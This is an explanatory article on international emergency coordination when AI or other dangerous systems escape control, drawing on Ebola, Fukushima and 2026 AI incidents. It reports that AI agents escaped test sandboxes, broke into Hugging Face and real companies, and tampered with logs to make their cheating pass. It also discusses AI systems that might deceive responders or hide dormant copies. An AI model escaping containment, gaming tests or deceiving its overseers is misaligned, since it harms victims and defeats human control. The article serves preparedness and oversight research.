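# International Coordination in Emergency Responses to Loss of Control over Dangerous Systems

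## What a loss-of-control emergency is and who would have to act

International coordination in a loss-of-control emergency is how states, firms and public agencies work together in the hours or days after a dangerous technology escapes the control of the people responsible for it. The technology may be a reactor, a laboratory virus, a self-copying computer program or an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Treaties and standing organisations exist to coordinate responses to nuclear accidents and epidemics. The arrangements for AI are new, limited and mostly voluntary, but the subject has quickly gained political attention. On 23 September 2026, the heads of AI firms briefed the UN Security Council on it (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

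Loss of control means that no one responsible for a dangerous system or material has effective control of it. An incident is any event in which control fails or nearly fails, regardless of how much harm results. A near miss is an incident that causes little harm but reveals a failure that could cause much more. An incident becomes an international emergency when one state or firm cannot contain it alone and others must act within hours or days. Containment is any measure that stops the system or material from spreading or doing further harm.

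### Materials, organisms, software and AI

The response depends on what has escaped. A lost radioactive source stays where someone left it, so responders have to find it and keep people away. A pathogen reproduces, and because no search will find every copy, responders have to break the chains of infection. A computer worm also copies itself, usually by following fixed instructions, and its author may be unable to recall it. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model plans and takes steps towards a goal by itself, choosing each action based on the result of the last.

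"Loss of control" has no settled meaning, even in older industries. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, surveyed its uses and found that nuclear authorities apply it both to a runaway chain reaction, as at Chernobyl, and to a mislaid radiation source. In aviation it can mean, among other things, that a remote pilot can no longer command an unmanned aircraft. This is perhaps the most similar to the AI case, because the machine keeps operating and nobody's commands have any effect.

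Theft, misuse and deliberate attack differ from loss of control because someone controls the system. Whether that is a thief with a radioactive source, a criminal using an AI model or an army directing a weapon, there is someone to arrest, deter or bargain with. After a loss of control, whoever was in charge of the system is usually the best source of help. But those affected will find the two hard to tell apart, because a radiation reading, a cluster of sick patients or a log of foreign logins shows what happened but gives little indication of whether anyone intended it.

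Cases can also change from one kind into the other. A thief may abandon a radioactive source he does not recognise. A criminal may steal a trained AI model's weights, the file of numbers that anyone with enough computing power can use to run the model. He may then fail to stop the agents he starts with it.

### How high to set the bar for AI

The International AI Safety Report 2026 sets a high threshold for loss of control. Its definition requires that "one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside of anyone's control" and that recovery be either impossible or extremely costly. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts this definition. The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which, as Stix and colleagues pointed out, left it unclear whether a hard but possible recovery counted. The 2026 definition includes such cases by covering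 recovery that is extremely costly.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, instead defines loss of control as a situation in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

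The difference between the two definitions would matter in the first hours. Nobody knows how hard it is to regain control until somebody has tried, so a duty officer who waited for the Safety Report's conditions to be met would start late. The firm running the system can in principle detect a failure of oversight itself. RAND's definition is therefore better for raising an alarm, though it would produce more false alarms, because almost any lapse of oversight over a very capable system could be catastrophic.

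Other definitions set no such minimum. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers any loss of the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A US Senate bill of September 2025 includes a system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended. On 1 July, the United Nations (2026) released a preliminary report by its scientific panel on AI. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the panel describes a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

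Stix and colleagues observe that the EU wording, read literally, covers a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. Such events are common. Hindustan Times reports that Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the thirty days to 7 August 2026. No government can convene its neighbours over every incident at that rate.

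The Apollo researchers tried to sort the small from the large. They read 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them, and kept the 12 that gave enough detail for an estimate of economic cost. They placed each on one scale for severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and another for persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). From this they drew three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Its cost stays below about $1.4 billion.
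- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and containment is difficult and perhaps very expensive, but possible. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as harm can be. The other four scenarios, all of human extinction, fall here.

The $1.4 billion line comes from a US government risk assessment of 2011, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once it cost $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that sum for inflation. Their scales run from 0 to 100 by the logarithm of cost, with $550 trillion at 100:

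score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The $1.4 billion line therefore falls at 62, and the least costly of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, falls at about 71. The paper uses the same cost estimate for both scales, which it acknowledges is a simplification. As a result, every scenario has the same score for severity and persistence, and the chart cannot show a modest harm that nobody can stop.

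The paper concludes that Deviation is not loss of control. This is a reasonable way to describe the literature, but responders need to classify an event before they know how much harm it will cause. The paper partly acknowledges this difficulty, noting that control may be lost gradually and that a Deviation may be an early sign of something much worse.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) grades the evidence of loss of control rather than the damage. Its warning levels run from 0, where there are no signs of trouble anywhere, through 2, where there are isolated incidents in real use, to 5, where corrective measures no longer work. The Safety Report's definition corresponds roughly to level 5, when other countries may be able to do little.

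### Who could do what

Somani and colleagues found that detection depends mostly on the firms that build AI systems. These developers test a model before release and monitor it afterwards, and outsiders check little of this work. A model may behave differently in a test than in use, and people can run and alter open models without anyone monitoring them. The RAND team found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. They also warned that firewalls and malware detection, though essential, may not contain an advanced system.

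Their remedies require action from both developers and governments. Developers should write escalation protocols, rehearse them, and prepare quick, flexible containment measures. Governments should consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise the alarm. Both should agree on a shared definition and criteria for detection. These recommendations were based on analysis and made a year before the incidents of summer 2026, and they have not been tested together in an emergency.

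Most of the other parties hold one useful power and lack the knowledge to use it well.

| Actor | What it can do alone | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Read the agents' logs, stop the runs it knows about, withdraw access to the model | Reach copies on machines it does not control |
| Computing provider, which rents out the machines | Suspend an account, cut machines off the network, preserve their disks | Tell a runaway agent from a customer's ordinary work |
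| Victim | Disconnect its systems, restore from backups, save evidence | Stop the source |
| National agency | Give orders to firms on its territory, where the law allows; bring in police and diplomats | Give orders abroad |
| Cyber response team, the specialists who handle break-ins for a country or sector | Trace traffic, help the victim, share technical signs of the intrusion with counterparts abroad | Compel a firm to act, or judge what the model may do next |
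| AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models | Test the same model and estimate what it is capable of | Switch anything off |
| Foreign government | Protect its own networks, act against machines on its soil | Check another government's account of events |
| International body | Convene states, circulate warnings, lend experts | Move faster than its members allow |

Preparation is uneven. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that Chinese authorities class AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and that a national standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025. In the United States, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) had already used loss of control as one of three scenarios to assess how well the federal government could detect and respond to AI threats. Yet two tabletop exercises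 with elements of such an incident, run by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' institute, exposed a wide gap in participants' understanding of its consequences. In practice, preparation is weakest at the international level. In late November 2026 the UN was still urging countries to work towards a common framework, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*.

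### The timing condition

Since no actor can finish the job alone, the response is a relay, and its legs add up. Start the clock when control fails, and let T be the time until the harm can no longer be undone. The response succeeds only if

detect + decide + notify + agree + act < T

An emergency response has five stages: detection, decision, notification, agreement and action. Detection ends when someone notices the incident, and decision ends when that party concludes that others must know. Notification is the formal warning to those the incident may affect, and it ends when they have received it. In the agreement stage, the parties settle who will do what. Action ends when the incident is contained.

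A delay at one stage can make the whole emergency response fail. According to dates given by Hindustan Times, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July 2026, six days after its agents had finished breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face. Acting faster in the later stages could not have made up for that delay.

Preparation can shorten some stages of the response. A trigger, which is a condition set in advance that obliges someone to escalate or report, shortens the decision. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes that loss of developer control or the escape of model weights should trigger escalation before anyone has confirmed harm, because the time to intervene is short and no single actor sees all the steps that lead to harm. Standing agreements shorten the fourth stage, and some steps can happen at the same time.

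Cutting a network connection may lengthen T, and every new copy of the system may shorten it. The legs also affect one another. Somani and colleagues note that containment may fail if a system has gained control of significant resources before anyone detects it, so slow detection also makes the last leg longer.

Gruetzemacher argues that a response should still work where detection and verification work badly. The sum makes this hard to accept for human responders. It is more plausible for automatic cut-offs that engineers have installed beforehand, which Gruetzemacher recommends for accidents that may unfold faster than people can decide what to do.

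### A case in four countries

Suppose a firm in country A gives a group of AI agents a long technical task. The agents run on machines the firm rents in countries B and C. While working on the task, they get onto the open internet and break into a hospital network in country D because its servers hold something they can use.

Hospital staff find they cannot open patient records. D's cyber response team sees stolen passwords and traffic from B and C, and traces the rental accounts to the firm in A. Relations between A and D are poor, and D's security service suspects an attack by A. The firm has noticed only that a task is taking longer than usual, and the providers in B and C have noticed nothing unusual about the customer, who pays on time.

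Suppose, with invented numbers, that the intrusion destroys the last clean backup of the records at hour 48. Detection takes 20 hours, D takes 8 more to decide to seek help abroad, and warning A, B and C takes another 6. The four governments then need 24 hours to agree on who will shut down which machines, and the shutdown takes 4. The total is 62 hours, which is 14 hours too late. Even an instantaneous shutdown would not have saved the records, since the other steps take 58 hours. But if B and C had promised beforehand to suspend machines on a confirmed request, and agreement took 6 hours instead of 24, the total would be 44 hours.

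The definitions give different results for this case. It meets RAND's if one accepts that a crippled hospital could lead to catastrophe. Nobody can say at hour 20 whether it meets the Safety Report's. On Apollo's scale it is probably a Deviation, because disrupting one hospital is unlikely to cost $1.4 billion. It is still an international emergency, because D cannot reach the machines and people may die while it waits for those who can.

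### What to check before borrowing from older cases

Most experience of such emergencies comes from reactors, epidemics and ordinary cyberattacks. Four differences decide how much of it carries over to AI.

The obvious difference between AI emergencies and older ones is speed, though AI emergencies are not always faster. Gruetzemacher describes systems of many agents that interact too quickly for people to intervene. But people can also lose control over months, as a system's performance drifts and its human monitors pay less attention. It is therefore useful to compare the time available to respond in the older case with the time available in the current one. A procedure that worked because a radioactive cloud took days to cross a border may fail against agents that need only minutes to act.

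AI models can also be copied more easily than a radiation source, which is a single object, or a virus, which needs hosts. Model weights are a file, and one unnoticed transfer can put a second copy beyond the developer's reach. Running the copy is harder than making it, because a large model needs specialised machines, power and a network, which responders may be able to cut off. Experience with epidemics is helpful for tracing the spread of copies but less so for stopping them from running, since health ministries cannot shut down a virus's hosts.

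Private ownership changes who knows first and who can act. Governments license and inspect nuclear plants, and often own them, so a treaty between governments reaches the people with the evidence fairly directly. In the four-country case, one firm has the logs, two others have the machines, and the damage is at a hospital. Each government has to get its facts from a company that may fear lawsuits or losing customers. In this respect, cyberattacks are a better precedent than nuclear accidents.

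The last difference is that an AI system, unlike a nuclear reactor, may adapt to what responders do. Gruetzemacher separates accidental loss of control, which stops when responders break the connections that sustain it, from adversarial loss of control, in which the system works against them. An adversarial system that has been contained might leave dormant copies on scattered devices, deceive the people removing it, or start up again once they relax. Gruetzemacher cites research showing deception and resistance to shutdown in AI models, which falls short of showing that a system could hold out against several governments. Still, the possibility affects even small choices, such as whether responders should discuss their plan on a network the system can read. Teams that fight human intruders already face that question.

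## Deciding that an incident is an international emergency

Nobody contains anything until someone has decided that there is an emergency. In the four-country case, officials in D spent eight hours deciding that the hospital's trouble was more than a domestic matter. Triggers, which can shorten that step, differ mainly in what they wait for:

- Harm already done. The parties escalate once deaths, injuries or losses reach a stated figure. The rule is simple to apply and raises few false alarms, but by the time it applies the damage exists.
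- A listed event. The parties escalate when something on an agreed list happens, such as one case of smallpox, however small the harm so far. This is fast, but only for dangers that the drafters foresaw.
- An abnormal change in a rate. The parties escalate when a count that is never zero, such as card fraud, rises well above its usual level. This suits harms that go on all the time, provided that someone has measured the usual level.

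### The four questions of Annex 2

The International Health Regulations, which bind the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), combine a list of diseases with a set of questions for assessing events. Both are in Annex 2, a one-page flowchart titled *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*. A government must notify WHO of any case of smallpox, polio from a wild-type virus, human influenza of a new subtype, or severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). Smallpox no longer circulates anywhere, so even a single case means something has gone badly wrong, perhaps in a laboratory.

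For other events, officials answer four questions:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international restrictions on travel or trade?

A government must report an event if it answers yes to at least two of the questions. If it answers yes to fewer, it keeps the event under review and answers the questions again as it learns more. For example, if three airport workers fall ill with a pneumonia that no laboratory can identify, the government must report it even if nobody has died, because the event is unusual and the disease could spread abroad. The questions also cover chemical and radiological events, according to the UK Government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*.

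"Serious" and "significant" are matters of judgement, and *Updating the International Health Regulations* (2021) lists the instrument's lack of clarity as one of the Regulations' main faults. Officials in different countries tend to agree only on the clear cases.

A government first decides whether to notify WHO of an event that *may* be an emergency. WHO's Director-General, advised by a committee of experts, then decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The low threshold for reporting allows early warnings, but it is of little use if the decision on whether to declare an emergency is delayed.

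### Ebola, March to August 2014

Ebola is on Annex 2's second list, which covers diseases that must always be assessed with the four questions but are not automatically notifiable. The West African outbreak began in December 2013, and Guinea and Liberia officially identified the virus in March 2014, according to PBS's *Ebola Outbreak Exposed “Organizational Failings” at WHO*. Guinea notified WHO that month. In April WHO told a press conference that the outbreak was unprecedented, but no international mobilisation followed. WHO received more warnings between May and July, and Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (2015) quotes reviewers who still could not tell why these had so little effect. The Director-General declared an international emergency on 8 August, after about 1,000 people had died. The outbreak eventually killed more than 11,000.

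The reviewers were the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), outside experts whom the Director-General had appointed. They called the delay "significant and unjustifiable" and gave many reasons for it:

- The facts were hard to establish. Surveillance was weak, families hid cases, organisations used conflicting definitions of a case, and some would not share their data.
- National authorities at first denied some of the cases and the extent of the outbreak, partly for fear of the economic consequences.
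- WHO was reluctant to challenge governments or damage their trade, and critics had attacked it for declaring an emergency over the H1N1 influenza of 2009.
- Earlier Ebola outbreaks had been small, so other countries discounted the warnings.

The panel did not rank these causes, and they may have reinforced one another. But missing data cannot be the whole explanation, because experienced WHO staff at headquarters and in the African regional office, some of whom had returned from the field, had sent messages about how serious the crisis was. The panel concluded that either the messages did not reach senior leaders or the leaders did not recognize their significance.

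It was also reasonable to fear the consequences of a declaration. More than 40 countries imposed travel or trade measures that went beyond WHO's advice, and these kept out staff and supplies as well as travellers. The panel wanted a review of possible sanctions against such measures. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) doubted that states would accept sanctions, since many felt that WHO and the affected countries had failed in their own duties first. An affected country therefore still has to expect serious harm from a declaration.

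The panel also objected that WHO could only declare a full emergency or nothing, and proposed an intermediate level of alert. WHO (2015) referred the idea to a review committee. The amendments that WHO (2024) later circulated to governments added a level above the existing declaration, for pandemics, but none below it. WHO gave a kind of intermediate alert at the press conference in April, and it failed to mobilise anyone. A formal intermediate level might have made it easier for a hesitant Director-General to act that month, but such a level is useful only if it commits people to do something, such as sending a team or releasing money.

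### The nuclear scale and Fukushima

Nuclear regulators already use a graded scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed in 1990. It runs from Level 1, an "anomaly", to Level 7, a "major accident", and each step represents roughly a tenfold increase in severity. A single death from radiation is rated Level 4. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island was rated Level 5, and Chernobyl was rated Level 7.

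The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) tells officials to judge an event in three areas: harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers inside a plant, and weakening of "defence in depth", the layers of safeguards meant to prevent an accident. The event's rating is the highest of the three results. If safeguards failed but nothing escaped and no one was hurt, the rating cannot exceed 3, however close the plant came to disaster. For large releases, officials rate the quantity of radioactive material released rather than the doses people received, because a good evacuation would keep doses low and make a grave accident look minor.

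The earthquake and tsunami struck Fukushima on 11 March 2011. Japan's atomic energy agency rated unit 1 at Level 4 on 13 March, and the next day the French regulator argued for 5 or 6 (Merrifield, 2011, *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?*). On 18 March the Japanese authorities gave units 1, 2 and 3 a provisional Level 5 each and unit 4 a Level 3 (Dalton, 2011, *Fukushima Daiichi Events Provisionally Rated INES Level 5*). The Japanese authorities raised the accident to Level 7 on 12 April, a month after the disaster began.

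METI's *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011), the industry ministry's announcement, sets out the calculation. Level 7 begins at several tens of thousands of terabecquerels, a measure of radioactivity, of iodine-131 or its equivalent. Japan's nuclear regulator estimated that the reactors had released 130,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131 and 6,100 of caesium-137. Caesium counts about forty times as much:

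130,000 + (6,100 × 40) ≈ 370,000 terabecquerels

That estimate was well above the threshold, though only about 7% of the Chernobyl release. A second Japanese estimate put the figure at 12%. The IAEA noted that the new rating also treated the three reactors as one event, whereas each had previously been rated Level 5 separately.

Many people took the new Level 7 rating to mean that the accident was getting worse. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan had to explain, in *Comments on INES Level 7 tentative estimation for Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, that conditions at the plant had not changed and that radiation nearby was gradually falling. Merrifield, a former US nuclear regulator who by then worked for a nuclear contractor, called the rating a "lagging indicator". He thought Japan should have raised it a week or two earlier, but also that Level 7 might be too high.

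The slow rating did not delay the evacuation, because the authorities had never made evacuation depend on the rating. The IAEA tells countries not to use INES to decide on emergency measures. INES is meant to inform the public, and a provisional rating reflects only what has happened so far, even if a much larger release is possible. A foreign government that had waited for Level 7 before preparing would have lost a month of preparation. Any scale that measures damage already done has the same limit, including the Apollo researchers' cost scale for AI.

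### Eight criteria for AI

The researchers who proposed escalating on loss of developer control or the escape of model weights have since tested a complete scheme on real cases. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, began with 27 possible considerations, drawn from AI law and older fields, and reduced them to eight criteria that an assessor applies in order:

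1. Causation: was AI a cause, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Scope: does existing law exclude the incident, for example because it is military?
3. Immediate escalation: did a model help someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did model weights get out, or did the developer lose control?
4. Pattern: does the incident share a root cause with recent ones? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
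5. Harm: has recognised harm occurred, and is it severe (Level 4) or catastrophic (Level 5)?
6. Spread: does containment need several countries?
7. Irreversibility: will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Near miss: did a narrowly averted incident reveal a failure that could affect other systems or countries?

An incident warrants immediate international coordination if it meets the third criterion or causes severe harm that spreads across borders. Less severe cross-border incidents and informative near misses lead to an "alert", which means sharing information or offering help. The assessor discards the rest. The assessment does not consider intent, because responders can rarely establish it in the first hours. The health regulations likewise apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

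The team then walked ten incidents through the criteria.

| Incident | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers use Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
| Users of the chatbot Grok make sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate | Severity, once grouped |
| Researchers find an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
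| Chatbot users of several firms suffer psychological harm | Escalate | Severity, once grouped |
| A coding agent publicly targets a software maintainer who rejected its work | Alert | Not explained |
| Indian police disrupt an alleged ricin plot | Discard | AI involvement unconfirmed |
| The Israeli military reportedly uses AI to pick targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to report a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard | AI not a cause |
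| Russian military intelligence funds AI-made fake news | Escalate | Pattern, spread, irreversibility |
| A linked network seeds AI training data with disinformation | Escalate | Pattern, spread, irreversibility |

The coding agent is the only case that the team classed as loss of control. Loss of developer control is a ground for immediate escalation, but nobody identified the agent's operator or the model behind it, so nobody could show that a developer had lost control. The operator might have told the agent to act as it did. The harm fell mainly on one person, far below Level 4. That seems to leave only the near-miss criterion, which leads to an alert rather than immediate escalation, because other agents could behave in the same way.

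If this is the reason, the trigger is least reliable when it is most needed, because it depends on a fact that only the developer or operator can confirm, and responders may be unable to identify either one for a runaway agent. Responders could instead presume loss of control when nobody claims an agent within a few hours, though this would cause more false alarms.

The causation test raises a similar problem. In the four-country case, D's cyber team saw stolen passwords and foreign traffic, but nothing that pointed to AI. An assessor who applied the first criterion strictly would have discarded the incident, as the team did with the ricin plot. The criterion allows for degrees of confidence, so a suspicion could be enough to continue, but the scheme would need to state how strong that suspicion must be.

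The test provides modest evidence. The scheme's designers chose the cases and judged the results, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. Their account of severity is also inconsistent. They report that the Grok and psychological-harm cases escalated because the combined harm was severe, but also that neither case reached Level 4 in any single category on the measured scale. None of the ten cases resembled the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, where OpenAI's agents plainly operated outside its control. The third criterion would have covered that case from the start, but OpenAI noticed the break-in only after it was over. Gomez and colleagues stress that a trigger works only if someone holds the data that set it off.

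### What the law counts as an incident

Two laws already define the AI incidents that firms must report. The EU AI Act has four categories of "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, uses the term "critical safety incident".

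Gomez and colleagues object that both laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. They read all four European categories as requiring harm, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. Under SB 53, the theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. But a developer may know its weights were stolen and never learn what the thief did with them, so the only party with evidence of the theft cannot tell whether it must report it. They find only one Californian clause that applies without confirmed harm, and it covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls. A firm whose agents had escaped but not yet hurt anyone would need evidence of such deception before it had to report the escape.

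The laws also differ in precision. California's threshold for catastrophe is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Smaller incidents with the same cause therefore don't meet it, even if their combined harm exceeds those figures. The European wording is too imprecise to apply quickly in an emergency, because an engineer would have to judge whether a model has infringed a fundamental-rights obligation. Gomez and colleagues prefer the EU's rules for financial firms, which set several moderate thresholds, among them 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption, or effects in two member states. Those rules also require firms to add up related incidents.

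An international trigger has to be separate from these laws and earlier, because a government that relies on them for its first warning will often get it too late. The laws are meant to inform a domestic regulator, not to call in other countries. Waiting for harm has some merit in them, since they impose duties that regulators enforce, and a court can establish a death more easily than a danger.

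Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If such cases alone were enough to trigger an emergency response, the response would never end. Gomez and colleagues propose the method banks use for fraud, in which staff escalate when losses exceed an agreed tolerance.

The same method might suit small losses of control. Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted 11.3 a day in the summer of 2026. If these were independent, chance would produce a day with 22 or more about once a year, so 22 would be a reasonable threshold. In practice, reports cluster when the press takes an interest, and a deleted file adds as much to the count as a crippled hospital. A trigger based on the daily count can therefore catch a spreading fault, but governments still need a list of qualifying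 events to catch a single grave one.

### How many false alarms are worth it

Each of these triggers will sometimes be wrong, and the acceptable number of errors depends on what they cost. Let p be the probability that a report concerns a real emergency, C the cost of escalating, and L the loss that early action averts. Escalation pays if

p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

If averting the loss would do 50 times as much good as raising the alarm does harm, officials should escalate when the probability of a real emergency is above 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. They should therefore escalate even when they are 95% sure that nothing is wrong, because the remaining 5% is above that threshold.

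Suppose that one report in 1,000 is real, and that a screening test catches 95% of real cases but also flags 2% of the others. Out of 100,000 reports, 100 are real and the test flags 95 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are real is

95 ÷ (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5%

About 4.5% of the test's alarms are real, which is more than twice the threshold. If each alarm causes a loss of 1, the 2,093 alarms cause a total loss of 2,093 and avert losses of 4,750. A duty officer would probably still call the test useless, because it gives 21 false alarms for each real one.

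Escalation would lose money, however, if the test flagged 5% of harmless reports instead of 2%, or if real emergencies were rarer than about one report in 2,300. Nobody knows how common real emergencies are among reports about AI, so any trigger adopted now is partly a guess, and those who set it should revise it as cases accumulate.

The calculation also assumes that people respond to every alarm. After enough false ones they stop. Let r be the share of alarms on which they still act in time, while each alarm costs as much as before. The benefit shrinks and the threshold rises:

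p > C ÷ (r × L)

At r = 40%, the threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%, so an alarm with a 4.5% chance of being real is no longer worth raising. The break-even point for that alarm is r = 44%, approximately. If every false alarm reduced the response by a twentieth and nothing restored it, responders would reach that point after about 16 false alarms, probably before the first real emergency. A false alarm therefore uses up a night's work and also weakens the response to later alarms.

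There is little historical evidence for this effect. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel mentioned the criticism over H1N1 as one of several reasons for the delay in the Ebola case. But that criticism made WHO slower to raise an alarm, whereas the effect at issue here is a slower response by governments once an alarm has been raised.

A small second check would help with both. Suppose an alert first goes to a few specialists from another organisation, who dismiss 90% of the false alarms and wrongly dismiss 5% of the real ones. About 90 real alarms and 200 false ones remain, so nearly a third are real. This is the strongest argument for an intermediate grade like the panel's or Gomez and colleagues' "alert". But the check takes time, and in the four-country case the backup was gone at hour 48. For the few events on an immediate-escalation list, the specialists should check the alert while the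 warning goes out.

The costs and benefits also fall on different parties. Suppose a firm bears the whole cost of an alarm, in lost customers and lawsuits, but only a tenth of the loss that the alarm averts. Its threshold for raising the alarm is then 20%, compared with 2% for the world as a whole. If the probability of an emergency is between the two, the firm gains by staying silent even though everyone else would want it to speak. Guinea and its neighbours faced much the same choice in 2014, and a better screening test would not have changed it.

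The most likely failure at this stage is therefore that people who already have the warning decide late because they are waiting for proof. The first sign would be that someone close to the incident reports it and gets no clear answer, as WHO's field staff did in 2014. In an AI firm, an engineer might report an agent on an outside network and receive only requests for more evidence, while nobody records whether the trigger applies. The hours between that first report and a written yes or no are easy to log, and logging them would make the delay visible while there was still time to act.

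## Getting the warning out of the firm

In an AI incident, the first evidence is usually on the developer's servers, which hold logs of what each agent did, the messages it sent to other agents and often its written reasoning. A victim sees only the traffic that reaches its machines, and may miss even that. Hugging Face detected the agents that broke into it in July 2026 but could not tell whose they were. Anthropic's models broke into three companies earlier that year, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The Australian government learned from an OpenAI email that its Medicare statistics portal had been broken into.

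A firm may hold the evidence for months without reading it. Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs to find the six that had gone wrong. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" (quoted in Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test of their hacking skills. They got out of a closed test environment through flaws in a server that supplied their software packages, then looked for material that would help them pass. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and, for Hugging Face's first steps, from The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

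| Date in 2026 | Who knew, and who told whom |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent leaving messages for other agents, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads responders to the test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that someone has taken administrator control of the package server, and take it offline |
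| 6 July | OpenAI tells JFrog, which makes the server's software, about the flaw |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack, which it has reported to law enforcement, without knowing who is behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
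| 19 July | A new alert reaches OpenAI, which begins stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The warning was first delayed inside OpenAI. By early July its staff had seen agents on the internet, agents exchanging messages and a server under hostile control, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the messages meant. They treated the events of 5 July as a server fault, repaired it and let the tests continue. OpenAI now accepts that some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

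The two firms were in contact on 17 July, but OpenAI was asking whether it was a victim. Each firm held part of the explanation, and when they compared evidence three days later, they matched it in less than a day. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the passwords that OpenAI found, and its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

Hugging Face's notice of 16 July probably helped, since it gave OpenAI's responders a known break-in to match against their own findings. The notice was far from complete. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how the company added a detailed timeline on 27 July and corrected a mistaken attribution to a third party on 30 July. Waiting two weeks for a version that needed no correction would have been worse.

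Only part of this account has outside support. A second report came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days' work at OpenAI's offices and states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. But OpenAI had asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the alert of 27 June, the server takeover and everything after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI is therefore the only source on who at the company knew what, and when.

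Outside investigators also have a reason to want the evidence early. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary that the agents tried to tamper with logs to make their cheating pass. METR has since called for independent investigations of such incidents. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests that narrower first inquiries could supply basic facts sooner, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

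OpenAI's account of its initial response describes dealings with Hugging Face, JFrog, lawyers and security consultants. It mentions no notice to a government.

### One contractor, four laboratories

Irregular is an Israeli start-up that AI firms hire to test how well their models can hack. Its tests use made-up companies in environments that are supposed to be closed. In spring 2026, some of these environments were mistakenly connected to the internet, and models from four laboratories broke into real companies. OpenAI's incident with Irregular was separate from the Hugging Face break-in, which happened in OpenAI's own tests, although several news reports merged the two.

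| Laboratory | How it learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Found the incidents in its own records on 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | From Irregular in late July, by Irregular's account | 4 August |
| Meta | From Irregular in late July, by Irregular's account | By 7 August |
| Google | From Irregular at the end of July | 18 September |

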